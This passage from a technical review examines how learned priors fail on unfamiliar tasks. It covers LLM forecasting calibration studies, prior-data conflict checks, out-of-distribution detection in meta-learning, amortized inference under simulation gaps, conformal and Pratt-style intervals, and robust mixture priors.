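Forecasting events that happen after a model's training data ends is a different test, because the model can't have memorised the outcomes. The kinds of question may still be familiar, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates. Many studies that use this test report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. Like log loss, it combines calibration with the ability to distinguish events that happen from those that don't.

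In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227 on 300 prediction-market questions settled after the tested models' training. The paper says expert human forecasters typically have a Brier score of 0.15 to 0.20 and an ECE of 3% to 5%. It concludes that the models' main weakness was calibration, although the human figures come from other questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested six models without internet access, and the strongest barely beat a forecaster who always gave the average frequency of the event. That forecaster is calibrated by construction, so a model with little information about the outcomes would do best to give the same forecast.

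Access to recent information makes a large difference. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 to eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The models could search only for material published before that date. Searching improved every model's Brier score, and the five best reached about 0.18. On the 54 questions that also had a betting market, the leading models matched the market's forecasts. But on about a quarter of all 287 questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. One recurring error was following a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, which more searching would probably not fix.

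Scientific advances are harder to forecast because they are less like earlier events. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models, the most recent being GPT-5.4, whether particular results would appear by a given date. For advances made after the models were trained, accuracy was between 45% and 53%, about the same as guessing. At that accuracy, a calibrated model would state about 50% confidence on nearly every question, but the models were substantially overconfident. The four models that could be tested on earlier advances did about as badly on those, so the difficulty comes from the kind of question as well as the date.

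*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tests a model's estimates of its own chances of solving open mathematical conjectures. The model chose problems in geometric analysis, gave a probability of solving each one, and then attempted them. The table covers the 87 problems in the main analysis.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
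| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The stated probabilities implied about 54 solutions, but the model found nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored. Part of the overconfidence may come from how the problems were selected. If the model chose the problems that seemed most promising, it would tend to choose those whose difficulty it had underestimated.

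The order of the probabilities was still useful. The model solved 6 of the 26 problems to which it gave at least 70%, but only 3 of the other 61. A mathematician could use this ranking to decide which problems to give the model first, but would need accurate probabilities to decide whether an attempt was worth making.

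## Can the data reveal that a task lies outside the prior?

An analyst usually has to judge whether a new task resembles the earlier ones from the new task's data alone. The standard approach is to measure how surprising those data are under the learned prior. This works well if the task is very unusual or has plenty of data. With little data, it misses many tasks whose intervals are wrong. Without any outcomes, it can't detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes.

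### How surprising are the data?

A prior and a likelihood together imply a forecast for the whole dataset, called the prior predictive distribution. For ten patients at one of the invented hospitals, the beta prior gives a 39% chance of no kidney injuries, 35% of one, 18% of two, 7% of three and 2% of four. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, proposed using this distribution to criticise a model. The prior predictive check computes

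p = Pr(m(Y) ≤ m(y))

where m is the prior predictive probability, y is the actual dataset and Y is a dataset drawn from the forecast. In words, p is the probability of getting data at least as improbable as the data that arrived. A 5% check raises an alarm if p is 5% or less.

For the hospital with 3 cases in ten patients, p is 9%, so the check raises no alarm. With 4 cases, p would be 2.5% and the check would raise one. If the hospital's true rate is 30%, only 35% of samples have 4 or more cases, so the check misses the hospital in the other 65%. The 95% interval includes 30% only with 6 or more cases, so it excludes the true rate in every sample that the check misses.

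This predictive check doesn't need a list of alternatives. The posterior can't replace it, because Bayes' rule only compares the options that the model allows. In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, Box (1982) describes an analyst who considers three models and calculates from the data that the third has a probability of 99.8%. If a model that nobody thought of is a thousand times more probable than those three together, the third model's probability is really about 0.1%.

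The check is less sensitive when the prior is vague. Box uses a prior centred on 20% and equivalent to 20 observations. With this prior, 3 successes in ten trials give a p-value of 0.42, and 8 successes give 0.0013. With a uniform prior over rates, every number of successes is equally probable, so the check cannot flag any result as surprising.

### Is the prior wrong, or the likelihood?

Surprising data can mean that the prior gives the true task too little probability, or that the likelihood is wrong for every task. Evans and Moshonov (2006) separate these problems in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* because more data can overcome a bad prior but not a bad likelihood.

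They apply Box's check only to a minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary of the data that keeps all the information about the task under the model. In the normal model with known σ, this statistic is the average. They prove that once the summary is known, the distribution of the remaining data doesn't depend on the prior. An analyst can therefore use the remaining data to check the likelihood and the summary to check the prior.

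Suppose σ = τ = 1, and 16 measurements have an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 2. The average is unremarkable, so it shows no sign of trouble with the prior. But if σ is 1, the probability of a standard deviation of 2 or more is less than one in a million, so the likelihood must be wrong. Evans and Moshonov recommend checking the likelihood first, since testing the prior makes no sense if the likelihood has failed.

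For a normal prior centred on 0, their check of the prior gives

p = 2 · [1 − Φ(|ȳ| / √(τ² + σ²/n))]

As n grows, p approaches the share of tasks under the prior that are at least as far from the prior's centre as the new task. This share is 4.6% for a task two prior standard deviations away and 0.3% for a task three away. With unlimited data, a check at the 5% level therefore flags every task more than 1.96 prior standard deviations from the centre, even though the posterior no longer depends on the prior.

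Evans and Moshonov therefore also ask whether a conflict matters in practice, by comparing the posterior with one from a noninformative prior. For the hospital with 3 cases in 10 patients, the most probable rate is 12.5% under the beta prior and 30% under a uniform one. If 30% of later patients also develop kidney injury, the gap falls to 5 percentage points after about 130 patients. With little data, this comparison nearly always finds a large difference, because a learned prior is meant to change the estimate. The comparison shows how much the estimate depends on the prior, but not whether the prior is right.

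Statisticians disagree about the details of the test. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) points out that the p-value can depend on which minimal sufficient statistic the analyst chooses, and instead measures how far the data move the posterior from the prior. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) treats no method as definitive, and suggests replacing a conflicting prior with progressively weaker ones until the conflict disappears. *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) extends these checks to simulators whose likelihood has no usable formula.

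### What a passed check is worth

In the normal model with σ = τ = 1 and one observation y, the prior predictive distribution has a standard deviation of √2, so a 5% check flags a task if y is more than 2.77 from the prior mean. If the task is three prior standard deviations from that mean, the check detects it only 59% of the time.

In the other 41% of draws, the observation passes the check, but the 95% interval never contains the true value of 3. The largest observation that passes is 2.77. Shrinkage halves it to 1.39, and the interval extends 1.39 above that, so it ends at 2.77. Smaller observations produce intervals that end even lower.

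The table shows how often the check raises an alarm and how often the interval contains the true value, both overall and when there is no alarm.

| Distance, in prior standard deviations | Observations | Alarm | Coverage, overall | Coverage, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 22% | 78% | 72% |
| 2 | 4 | 35% | 88% | 82% |
| 2 | 16 | 47% | 93% | 88% |
| 3 | 1 | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| 3 | 4 | 95% | 76% | 0% |
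| 3 | 16 | over 99.9% | 90% | 0% |

Coverage is lower among the draws that pass the check than among all draws. An observation raises an alarm when noise pushes it away from the prior mean, and that same noise offsets the shrinkage. For a task two prior standard deviations from the prior mean, with one observation, the interval contains the true value in practically every draw that raises an alarm. The misses come from draws whose noise pushes the observation towards the prior mean, which makes the task look ordinary.

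If new tasks come from the prior, the interval has 95% average coverage for every value of y, so passing the check doesn't change average coverage. Coverage is lost only for the unusual tasks that the check is meant to find.

If the task is far enough from the prior, more data improve the check faster than they improve the interval's coverage. At three prior standard deviations, four observations raise the alarm rate to 95%, while coverage is only 76%. At two prior standard deviations, coverage has reached 93% with sixteen observations, but the alarm rate is still below 50%.

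A stricter check finds more unusual tasks but causes more false alarms. With one observation, a check that flags 20% of tasks drawn from the prior would flag the task three prior standard deviations from the mean 88% of the time. Even if the check flags only 5% of tasks drawn from the prior, most alarms can be false. If 1% of new tasks are three prior standard deviations away and the rest come from the prior, only about 11% of this check's alarms come from the distant tasks.

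Checking many new tasks together is more informative. If 100 new hospitals come from the earlier population, about five should raise an alarm. Twenty alarms would be strong evidence that the population has changed, though they wouldn't show which hospitals have misleading intervals.

### Meta-learners that flag unfamiliar tasks

Some meta-learning methods include a similar check. *Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning for Multimodal Task Distributions* introduced UNLIMITD in 2022, and Park, Almecija and colleagues (2026) describe its successor, LUMA, in *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning*. LUMA works as follows:

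1. It approximates a neural network's output as a linear function of small changes to the weights.
2. It places a normal distribution over these changes. The prior predictive distribution of a task's outcomes is then also normal, with a mean m and covariance matrix S that have exact formulas.
3. It adjusts the network and the distribution to make the data from earlier tasks as probable as possible.
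4. For a new task with K labelled examples, it computes the negative log-likelihood of their outcomes y. A high value is a sign that the task is unfamiliar.

The score in step 4 is

½ · [(y − m)ᵀS⁻¹(y − m) + ln det S + K ln 2π]

For one observation in the normal example, this is y²/4 plus a constant, so it ranks tasks in the same order as Box's check. With several examples, the covariance matrix matters, because five points on a straight line may each be plausible for a sine curve even though no familiar sine curve passes through all five. If the earlier tasks form separate groups, LUMA uses a mixture of normal distributions.

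Park and colleagues tested detection on simple curves. In one experiment, sine curves were familiar, but straight lines and parabolas were not. In the other, sine curves and lines were both familiar. The table shows the AUC, the probability that an unfamiliar task gets a higher score than a familiar one, with five labelled examples. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Sine curves familiar | Sine curves and lines familiar |
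|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic MAML | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Bayesian MAML | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Neural process | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Gaussian process, learned kernel | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| LUMA | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The neural process detected unfamiliar curves almost perfectly when there was one familiar kind, but performed close to chance when there were two. Park and colleagues attribute this to its encoder, which reduces each task to a single vector. The Gaussian process scored below 0.5, so it tended to rate unfamiliar tasks as more familiar than the real training tasks.

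A check with a high AUC can still miss many tasks outside the prior. In the normal example with one observation, comparing tasks three prior standard deviations from the prior mean with tasks drawn from the prior gives an AUC of about 0.92, but the 5% check misses 41% of the distant tasks. LUMA's near-perfect scores leave much less room for such misses, but they come only from distinguishing simple curves that are very different, parabolas from sine curves and lines. The method currently works only for regression.

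### Unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar relations

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Secure Out-of-Distribution Task Generalization with Energy-Based Models*, found that the uncertainty of existing Bayesian meta-learners did not reliably show when a task was unfamiliar. They give two reasons. First, the methods often use simple priors, such as normal distributions, which may fit the real task distribution badly. Second, the methods model the outcomes given the inputs, but not the inputs themselves, so their uncertainty may not rise when the inputs are unfamiliar but their relation to the outcomes is familiar.

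Their experiments included both kinds of change. In the first, the unfamiliar tasks were sine curves with a new amplitude, phase or frequency, over the same range of inputs. In the second, all the tasks involved predicting how strongly molecules bind to a drug target, and the unfamiliar ones had molecules of different sizes. The table compares the AUC of two scores. "Spread" is the average standard deviation of the forecasts, and "misfit" is how badly the adapted model fits the task's labelled examples. The ABML method learns a normal distribution over network weights.

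| Method | Curves, spread | Curves, misfit | Molecules, spread | Molecules, misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABML | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| F-PACOH | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Neural process | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.17 |

The results for F-PACOH fit its design, which keeps the prior wide where earlier tasks have no data. Its uncertainty estimates detected unfamiliar molecules fairly well but were no better than guessing for unfamiliar curves. The misfit score, which uses the observed outcomes, detected unfamiliar curves much better but failed badly on the molecules for two of the three methods. An analyst who uses only one score therefore needs to know which kind of change to expect.

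Chen and colleagues propose an alternative that covers both, using energy functions, which are neural networks that give low values to plausible inputs and high values to implausible ones. Their method summarises each task as a vector. One energy function scores the task's inputs and outcomes together, given the vector, and another scores the vector itself. The sum of the two is the alarm score, which had an AUC of 0.977 on the curves and 0.998 on the molecules. Unlike Box's p, an energy has no fixed scale, so the analyst needs familiar tasks for comparison to choose a threshold.

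The warnings about the molecular tasks were justified, since the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes averaged 0.53 on familiar tasks and 0.07 on unfamiliar ones. On image classification, the energy score also detected unfamiliar datasets better than the alternatives, with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. Before classifying a flagged task's images, the method moves the task's vector back towards the familiar region, but this raised accuracy on unfamiliar datasets only from 59.2% to 60.2%.

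All of these scores for an unfamiliar relation require outcomes. The probability of an input x and outcome y can be written as

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Unlabelled data provide evidence only about the distribution of inputs, p(x). Suppose 20% of patients at the earlier hospitals received a certain drug, and 40% of those patients developed kidney injury. A new hospital also gives the drug to 20% of its patients, but as a routine precaution, and only 10% of them develop kidney injury. If the patients' other characteristics are also the same, even a million records without outcomes would look like those from the earlier hospitals. With outcomes for only 20 patients who received the drug, a test at the 5% level would have an 87% chance of rejecting a model that is certain the risk is 40%.

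A new relation sometimes comes with new inputs. For example, a hospital that gives the drug more freely may have more patients receiving it. Covariate shift can also be harmless if the learned relation still holds for the new inputs. An alarm based on inputs alone is therefore a reason to collect outcomes, but they may still be needed when there is no alarm.

### When a network leaves the Bayesian answer

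The calculations for the normal model assume that the posterior follows Bayes' rule. In many sciences, researchers instead approximate the posterior with a network trained on simulations, as in prior-data fitted networks. This is called amortized inference. For example, the network may infer an epidemic's infection and recovery rates from case counts. A difference between the simulator and reality is called a simulation gap.

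*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software library for amortized inference, contrasts amortized networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). If MCMC converges, it gives the posterior that Bayes' rule implies for the assumed model, however poor that model is. An amortized network is trained only on simulated data, so when real data look different, its output may not correspond to any Bayesian update. In that case, formulas for the error of an exact posterior no longer apply.

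In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) compare a neural network's posterior with one from Monte Carlo, using a model of reaction times in psychological experiments. The two nearly matched when the simulator was right. They differed considerably when the data included occasional slow responses from mind wandering, which the simulator left out. The researchers also note that a network can fail when the simulator is correct but the prior is wrong, because training then includes too few examples of the relevant parameters.

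Even a small gap between the simulator and the real data can distort a posterior. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) gives an example in which making 10% of the data one-sided outliers substantially distorted a posterior based on a network that approximates the likelihood. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, tested standard networks on four problems with a simulation gap. Their score is the difference between the coverage of the posterior regions and the nominal level, averaged over levels. A score of 0 means good calibration, and −0.5 would mean that the regions never contain the true values.

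| Problem | What the training simulations got wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour growth | Missing cells in tumour cores | −0.44 |
| Epidemic | 5% of weekend infections recorded on Mondays | −0.45 |
| Pendulum | Measurement noise of 20% instead of 5% | −0.45 |
| Stellar spectra | Prior from the wrong population of stars | −0.29 |

The stellar problem is the closest to a misplaced learned prior, because the simulator itself was correct. The network was still clearly overconfident.

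Kühmichel and colleagues describe checks for several stages of an analysis. Before using real data, researchers can simulate new datasets and test whether the network recovers their parameters and whether its intervals have the right coverage. Failing either check reveals a problem, but passing both doesn't prove that the posterior is correct. These checks also can't detect a simulation gap, which is a mismatch between simulated and real data, because they use only simulated data.

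To compare real data with simulated data, researchers can have the network compress each dataset into a few summary numbers, then measure how unusual the real dataset's numbers are among the simulated ones. Adding a term to the training loss can make the simulated summaries approximately normally distributed, so that a simple measure of distance works. Schmitt and colleagues developed a version of this check that needs no real data during training.

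Schmitt and colleagues found that a network with the minimum number of summaries could miss errors in the assumed noise. A network that has to infer only a mean can discard the spread of the data, just as the average of the 16 measurements did not reveal that their standard deviation was too large. As a general rule, Kühmichel and colleagues recommend at least two to four times as many summaries as parameters.

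Researchers can also test how much the result depends on their assumptions. If the network takes the width of the prior as an additional input, they can vary it and see how the posterior changes. They can also compare several independently trained networks, though these may all share the simulator's errors. If a check flags a dataset and the likelihood has a formula, reweighting samples from the network's posterior can bring it closer to the exact posterior. This reduces the network's approximation error but doesn't fix errors in the prior or the likelihood.

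Some errors produce data that look ordinary. O'Callaghan and colleagues note that a faulty simulator can still generate summaries within the familiar range, and that explaining the gap between simulator and reality without known parameter values always requires an assumption about its form. In the normal model, suppose an instrument reads one unit too high. A task with a true mean of 0 then produces the same data as a task with a true mean of 1 and an accurate instrument, so both pass the check equally often. With a hundred observations and σ = τ = 1, the interval is about 0.4 wide and centred near 1, even when the true mean is 0. More measurements from the same instrument would only make it narrower.

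## Which methods stay valid when the learned prior is wrong?

A check can miss a task whose interval is wrong, and when it does flag one, the analyst still needs an interval to report. Some methods use the learned prior only to shorten intervals, so a wrong prior makes the intervals wider but does not reduce their coverage. Others rely on the earlier tasks for their coverage, or limit the harm from a wrong prior but do not guarantee coverage. The choice depends largely on how much labelled data the new task has.

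### A prior that affects only the width

In 1963, Pratt found a way to use a prior without losing coverage on any task. As Hoff explains, Pratt's interval has the smallest expected width under the prior among all intervals with exactly 95% coverage for every true mean. The construction has three steps:

1. A 95% confidence interval contains every candidate mean that a test at the 5% level doesn't reject. If each test wrongly rejects the true mean 5% of the time, the interval contains it 95% of the time.
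2. The ordinary test splits the 5% equally between unusually low and unusually high observations. Any other split, such as 4% and 1%, gives the same coverage, and the split can differ between candidates.
3. For each candidate, Pratt uses the test that is most likely to reject it when the data come from the prior predictive distribution. For a candidate far above the prior mean, nearly all of the 5% goes to low observations, because those are the ones the prior predicts.

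In the normal model with σ = τ = 1, a prior mean of 0 and one observation, the ordinary test rejects a mean of 3 if the observation is below 1.04 or above 4.96. Pratt's test rejects it if the observation is below 1.36, and almost never because the observation is too high. If the true mean is 3, both tests reject it exactly 5% of the time.

| Observation | Ordinary interval | Pratt's interval | Posterior interval |
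|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.96 to 1.96 | −1.64 to 1.64 | −1.39 to 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.04 to 4.96 | 0.43 to 4.64 | 0.11 to 2.89 |
| 10 | 8.04 to 11.96 | 2.79 to 11.64 | 3.61 to 6.39 |

For tasks drawn from the prior, Pratt's interval is about 12% shorter than the ordinary one on average, while the posterior interval is 29% shorter. For a task whose true mean is three prior standard deviations from the prior mean, Pratt's interval is about 8.5% longer than the ordinary one on average. However, it contains the true mean 95% of the time, compared with 41% for the posterior interval.

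Pratt's interval also widens when the observation is far from the expected value. At an observation of 10, it is more than twice as wide as the ordinary interval. Yu and Hoff mention other intervals that instead return to the ordinary one for such observations.

Pratt assumed that the analyst knows σ and has a prior. Yu and Hoff instead allowed σ to be unknown and estimated each group's prior from the other groups' data. They call the result a "frequentist, assisted by Bayes" (FAB) interval. Its coverage is exact for every group, even if the groups' true means are not normally distributed or the estimated prior is poor.

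For the Minnesota radon data, the FAB intervals were narrower than the ordinary ones in 77 of 82 counties, and the ordinary intervals were 30% wider on average. This gain is larger than Pratt's limit of about 15%, which applies when σ is known. In a county with two measured homes, the ordinary interval's multiplier is 12.7, but putting the whole 5% error probability on one side would lower it to 6.3.

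These intervals protect against a wrong prior but not a wrong likelihood, because they still require the measurements within each county to be normally distributed.

### Calibrating on the new task's own data

Conformal prediction doesn't need a normal likelihood. It produces a prediction set for the next outcome, not an interval for the task's true mean. The standard version works as follows:

1. Set aside n patients whose outcomes are known, and compute a score for each that measures how badly the forecast fitted, such as the absolute error.
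2. Let k be 0.95 · (n + 1), rounded up, and find the k-th smallest score.
3. For a new patient, include every outcome whose score would be no higher than this threshold.

If the patients are exchangeable, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. Therefore, even if the forecasts are poor, the set contains the outcome with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 95%.

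The calculation works only if k is at most n, since there are only n scores to choose from. This means that

0.95 · (n + 1) ≤ n, and therefore n ≥ 19

For a 95% set with 19 patients, the threshold is the highest of their scores, and the new patient's score exceeds it at most 5% of the time. With 18 patients, the new score could exceed the highest 5.3% of the time, so the 95% set has to include every possible outcome. A hospital with ten patients can get a 90% set but not an informative 95% set.

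A wrong prior makes the set larger. Suppose outcomes vary around a true mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 1, but the model always forecasts 0. With plenty of calibration data, the 95% set runs from about -4.64 to 4.64, a width of 9.3, compared with 3.9 for a model that knows the true mean.

The guarantee is also an average over calibration samples. With 19 patients, about one sample in seven gives a threshold that covers fewer than 90% of later patients. *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) cites a recommendation to calibrate on at least a few hundred examples.

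If a task has few labels, setting some aside for calibration leaves even fewer for training. *Few-Shot Calibration of Set Predictors via Meta-Learned Cross-Validation-Based Conformal Prediction* (Park, Cohen and Simeone, 2022) uses cross-validation so that every example is used for both. Its method, meta-XB, also uses earlier tasks to learn training settings that make the prediction sets small.

Meta-XB keeps the guarantee for each task separately, because the guarantee holds for any settings chosen before the new task's data arrive. If each example is left out in turn, a 95% set still needs at least 19 examples and a 90% set at least nine. On a novel task, unsuitable learned settings may make the sets large, but coverage is still at least the nominal level.

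### What correction does for tabular models

*Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (Park, Park and Chang, 2026) applies conformal prediction to TabPFN-v3 and TabICLv2. The score for each observed outcome is the total probability the model assigns to outcomes at least as likely, under its forecast, as the observed one. If the forecasts are right, 95% of the scores fall below 0.95. For one simulated task with TabPFN, the threshold had to be about 0.968 for 95% coverage. The resulting prediction set can consist of several separate intervals, which helps when the forecast has more than one peak.

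The uncorrected and corrected models each had 1,536 labelled rows. The uncorrected models used all of them as context, while the corrected models used 512 as context and 1,024 for calibration. On nine kinds of simulated task, the average coverage of the uncorrected 95% sets was 88% to 95% for TabPFN and 93% to 98% for TabICL. After correction, average coverage was between 94.7% and 95.4% for both TabPFN and TabICL.

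The table shows the results on three real datasets. To measure the group error, the researchers divided the rows into ten groups with similar inputs and averaged the gap between each group's coverage and 95%, weighting groups by size. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | Coverage before | Coverage after | Increase in width | Group error before | Group error after |
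|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal rankings, TabPFN | 91.5% | 94.8% | 26% | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Journal rankings, TabICL | 92.9% | 94.9% | 23% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Anime scores, TabPFN | 88.5% | 95.0% | 26% | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Anime scores, TabICL | 91.4% | 95.0% | 9% | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Insurance claims, TabPFN | 92.9% | 94.9% | 17% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Insurance claims, TabICL | 93.8% | 95.1% | 11% | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Some of the extra width comes from giving the model less context. With the same context, the correction alone made TabPFN's sets 15% wider on the journal data. On one simulated problem, the sets more than doubled in width. Where TabICL's coverage was too high, at 98%, the correction instead made its sets 30% narrower.

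The method applies one threshold to all rows, so it can raise coverage in groups that already had enough. On the journal data, correction reduced TabICL's average error in only five of the ten groups. Similarly, TabReliBench found that conformal correction did not reliably fix the worst regions.

The calibration and test rows also came from the same datasets, as the guarantee requires. An analyst with a new task would need labelled rows from that task for calibration, and an analyst with a thousand such rows depends much less on the prior.

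### Borrowing calibration from other tasks

A task with fewer than 19 labels can't support a useful 95% conformal set by itself. Fisch and colleagues therefore calibrate on other tasks:

1. On some of the earlier tasks, they train one model to score how badly an outcome fits a task's few examples, and another to predict from those examples the threshold below which 95% of the task's scores fall.
2. On l other earlier tasks, the calibration tasks, they add the same correction to every predicted threshold. They choose the smallest correction for which the sum of the tasks' coverages, divided by l + 1, is at least 95%.
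3. They add this correction to the predicted threshold for the new task.

If the new task and the calibration tasks are exchangeable, then

Pr(the set contains the outcome) ≥ 0.95

where the probability averages over tasks as well as over examples. Dividing by l + 1 counts the new task as if its coverage were zero, so the method needs at least 19 calibration tasks, just as ordinary conformal prediction needs 19 examples.

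Fisch and colleagues compared their method with conformal prediction on the new task alone, using the same kind of learned score. The new task had 16 labelled examples for the drug data and 16 per class for the other two problems. The table shows the average number of labels in the prediction set, out of ten, for those two problems and the width of the interval for the drug data.

| Problem | Own data only, 95% | With other tasks, 95% | Own data only, 90% | With other tasks, 90% |
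|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 10 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Relations between words in a sentence | 10 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Drug activity | Infinite | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

At a target coverage of 95%, the prediction sets based only on the new task were useless, as expected with fewer than the minimum of 19 calibration examples. The sets calibrated on other tasks were much smaller, and their average coverage was at least 95%.

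This guarantee fails for a novel task because it isn't exchangeable with the other tasks. In the normal model with σ = τ = 1, a method with no examples from the new task gives every task the same set, from −2.77 to 2.77. This set has 95% average coverage, but it contains only 41% of outcomes in a task whose true mean is 3, and fewer than 0.1% if the mean is 6.

Examples from the new task can help because the predicted threshold depends on them. If the predicted threshold approaches the right one as the number of examples grows, coverage approaches 95% for every task. Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary conformal prediction also works well with that many examples.

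Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning*, wanted a stronger guarantee, in which most individual tasks have good coverage. Their method, Meta-PS, satisfies

Pr[Pr(coverage on the new task ≥ 1 − ε) ≥ 1 − α] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over new tasks and the few examples used to adapt the model to them, and the outer probability is over the calibration tasks and their data. With ε = α = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the guarantee is that at least 90% of new tasks have coverage of at least 90%, except when the calibration data are very unrepresentative, which happens in at most 1 in 100,000 draws.

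Meta-PS first finds a safe threshold for each calibration task, then chooses one cautious enough for nearly all of those tasks and applies it to the new task. With the values above, this takes at least 225 calibration tasks, because the method allows half of α for errors in the second step and 0.95²²⁵ is just under 0.00001.

In one test, the tasks were US health surveys from different states and years, and the model predicted the risk of a heart attack. The researchers calibrated on surveys from 2015 to 2019 and tested on those from 2020. Meta-PS had an error rate below 10% in at least 90% of trials, while the method of Fisch and colleagues did not. Testing on a later year is slightly harder than testing on a random split, but the 2020 surveys still came from the same programme.

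Like the PAC-Bayes limit on the share of tasks that fail badly, this guarantee doesn't cover a task chosen because it is unusual. The paper gives the example of adapting a self-driving car's image classifier to Alaska after calibrating it in other states. The guarantee would apply if Alaska were drawn at random from the same distribution of regions as those states, but not if engineers chose it because its roads are unusually snowy.

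### Priors that give way to the data

Using a heavy-tailed prior can also reduce the error caused by a wrong prior. A normal prior pulls an estimate harder the further the data are from its centre, while a heavy-tailed prior eventually pulls less. For an observation of 10 with a noise standard deviation of 1, a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives a posterior mean of 5. A Student's t prior centred at 0, with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, gives about 9.6.

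Clinical trials use a related idea to borrow information from the control patients of earlier trials. A robust mixture prior combines a historical component, based on those patients, with a vague one. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) describes the components as competing models, one that borrows from the historical data and one that ignores it. Analysts who are more sceptical of the historical data give the vague component more weight.

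The new data update both components and their weights. If w is the initial weight of the historical component, and h and v are the probabilities that the historical and vague components gave to the new data, then

updated weight = w · h / [w · h + (1 − w) · v]

*Qualify-Then-Borrow* (2026) uses a uniform distribution as the vague component and gives each component an initial weight of 50%. For the invented hospital, let the historical component be the beta prior with parameters 4 and 36. If 3 of the ten patients develop kidney injury, the calculation is as follows:

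1. The historical component gave this result a probability of 6.6%. The uniform component gave it 9.1%, since it considers all eleven possible counts equally likely.
2. The historical component's weight falls to 0.066/(0.066 + 0.091), or 42%.
3. The historical component now has an average rate of 14% and the vague one an average of 33%, so the combined forecast is about 25%.
4. The 95% interval runs from about 7% to 57%, compared with 6% to 25% under the beta prior alone.

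At a hospital with a true rate of 30%, the mixture's interval contains the true rate in 84% of samples of ten patients, compared with 5% for the beta prior alone. However, the mixture also widens the intervals for ordinary hospitals. With one case in ten patients, for example, the upper end rises from about 20% to 30%.

The historical component loses weight gradually. With 30 cases in 100 patients, it still has a weight of 9%. *Qualify-Then-Borrow* also warns that the weight isn't the share of historical patients that the analysis borrows.

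The vague component can also be too wide. Suppose the historical component is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, σ is 1, and the observation is 5. If the vague component has a standard deviation of 10, the historical weight falls from 50% to 1.5%. If that standard deviation is 10,000 instead, the historical weight rises from 50% to 93%, because the vague component spreads its probability so thinly that it predicts the observation even worse than the historical component does.

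Statisticians have therefore often recommended a moderately wide component. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) argues that a very wide one can also work if the analyst chooses its width and weight together. In this example, the historical component's initial weight would have to be only about 0.1% to offset the greater width.

The US Food and Drug Administration had draft guidance on Bayesian methods by June 2026, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026), but statisticians still disagree about how to judge borrowing. Recent papers show that borrowing can't increase a trial's power (its chance of detecting a treatment that works) if the trial must keep the usual limit on false positives. For example, when testing whether a normal mean is above a certain value, the ordinary test is already the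 most powerful for every true mean above that value. No interval method is best for every true mean, which is why Pratt's intervals can be shorter on average.

Viele, in *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?*, replies that this depends on what the limit on false positives is meant to control. If the aim is fewer false positive conclusions, borrowing historical data for the control group can be the better choice. This resembles the disagreement over average and task-specific coverage, since borrowing looks better when the analyst cares about results over many trials than when a guarantee must hold for every possible control rate.

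### Working with a range of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis replaces the single prior with a class of priors and reports the range of answers. Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, use density ratio classes. The analyst chooses a lower function l(θ) and an upper function u(θ), and the class contains every prior whose density fits between them after rescaling. Bayes' rule multiplies both functions by the likelihood, so the posteriors form a class of the same kind. The highest posterior probability that any of these priors gives to a set of tasks E is

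∫u over E / (∫u over E + ∫l outside E)

where l and u are the updated functions. Swapping l and u gives the lowest probability.

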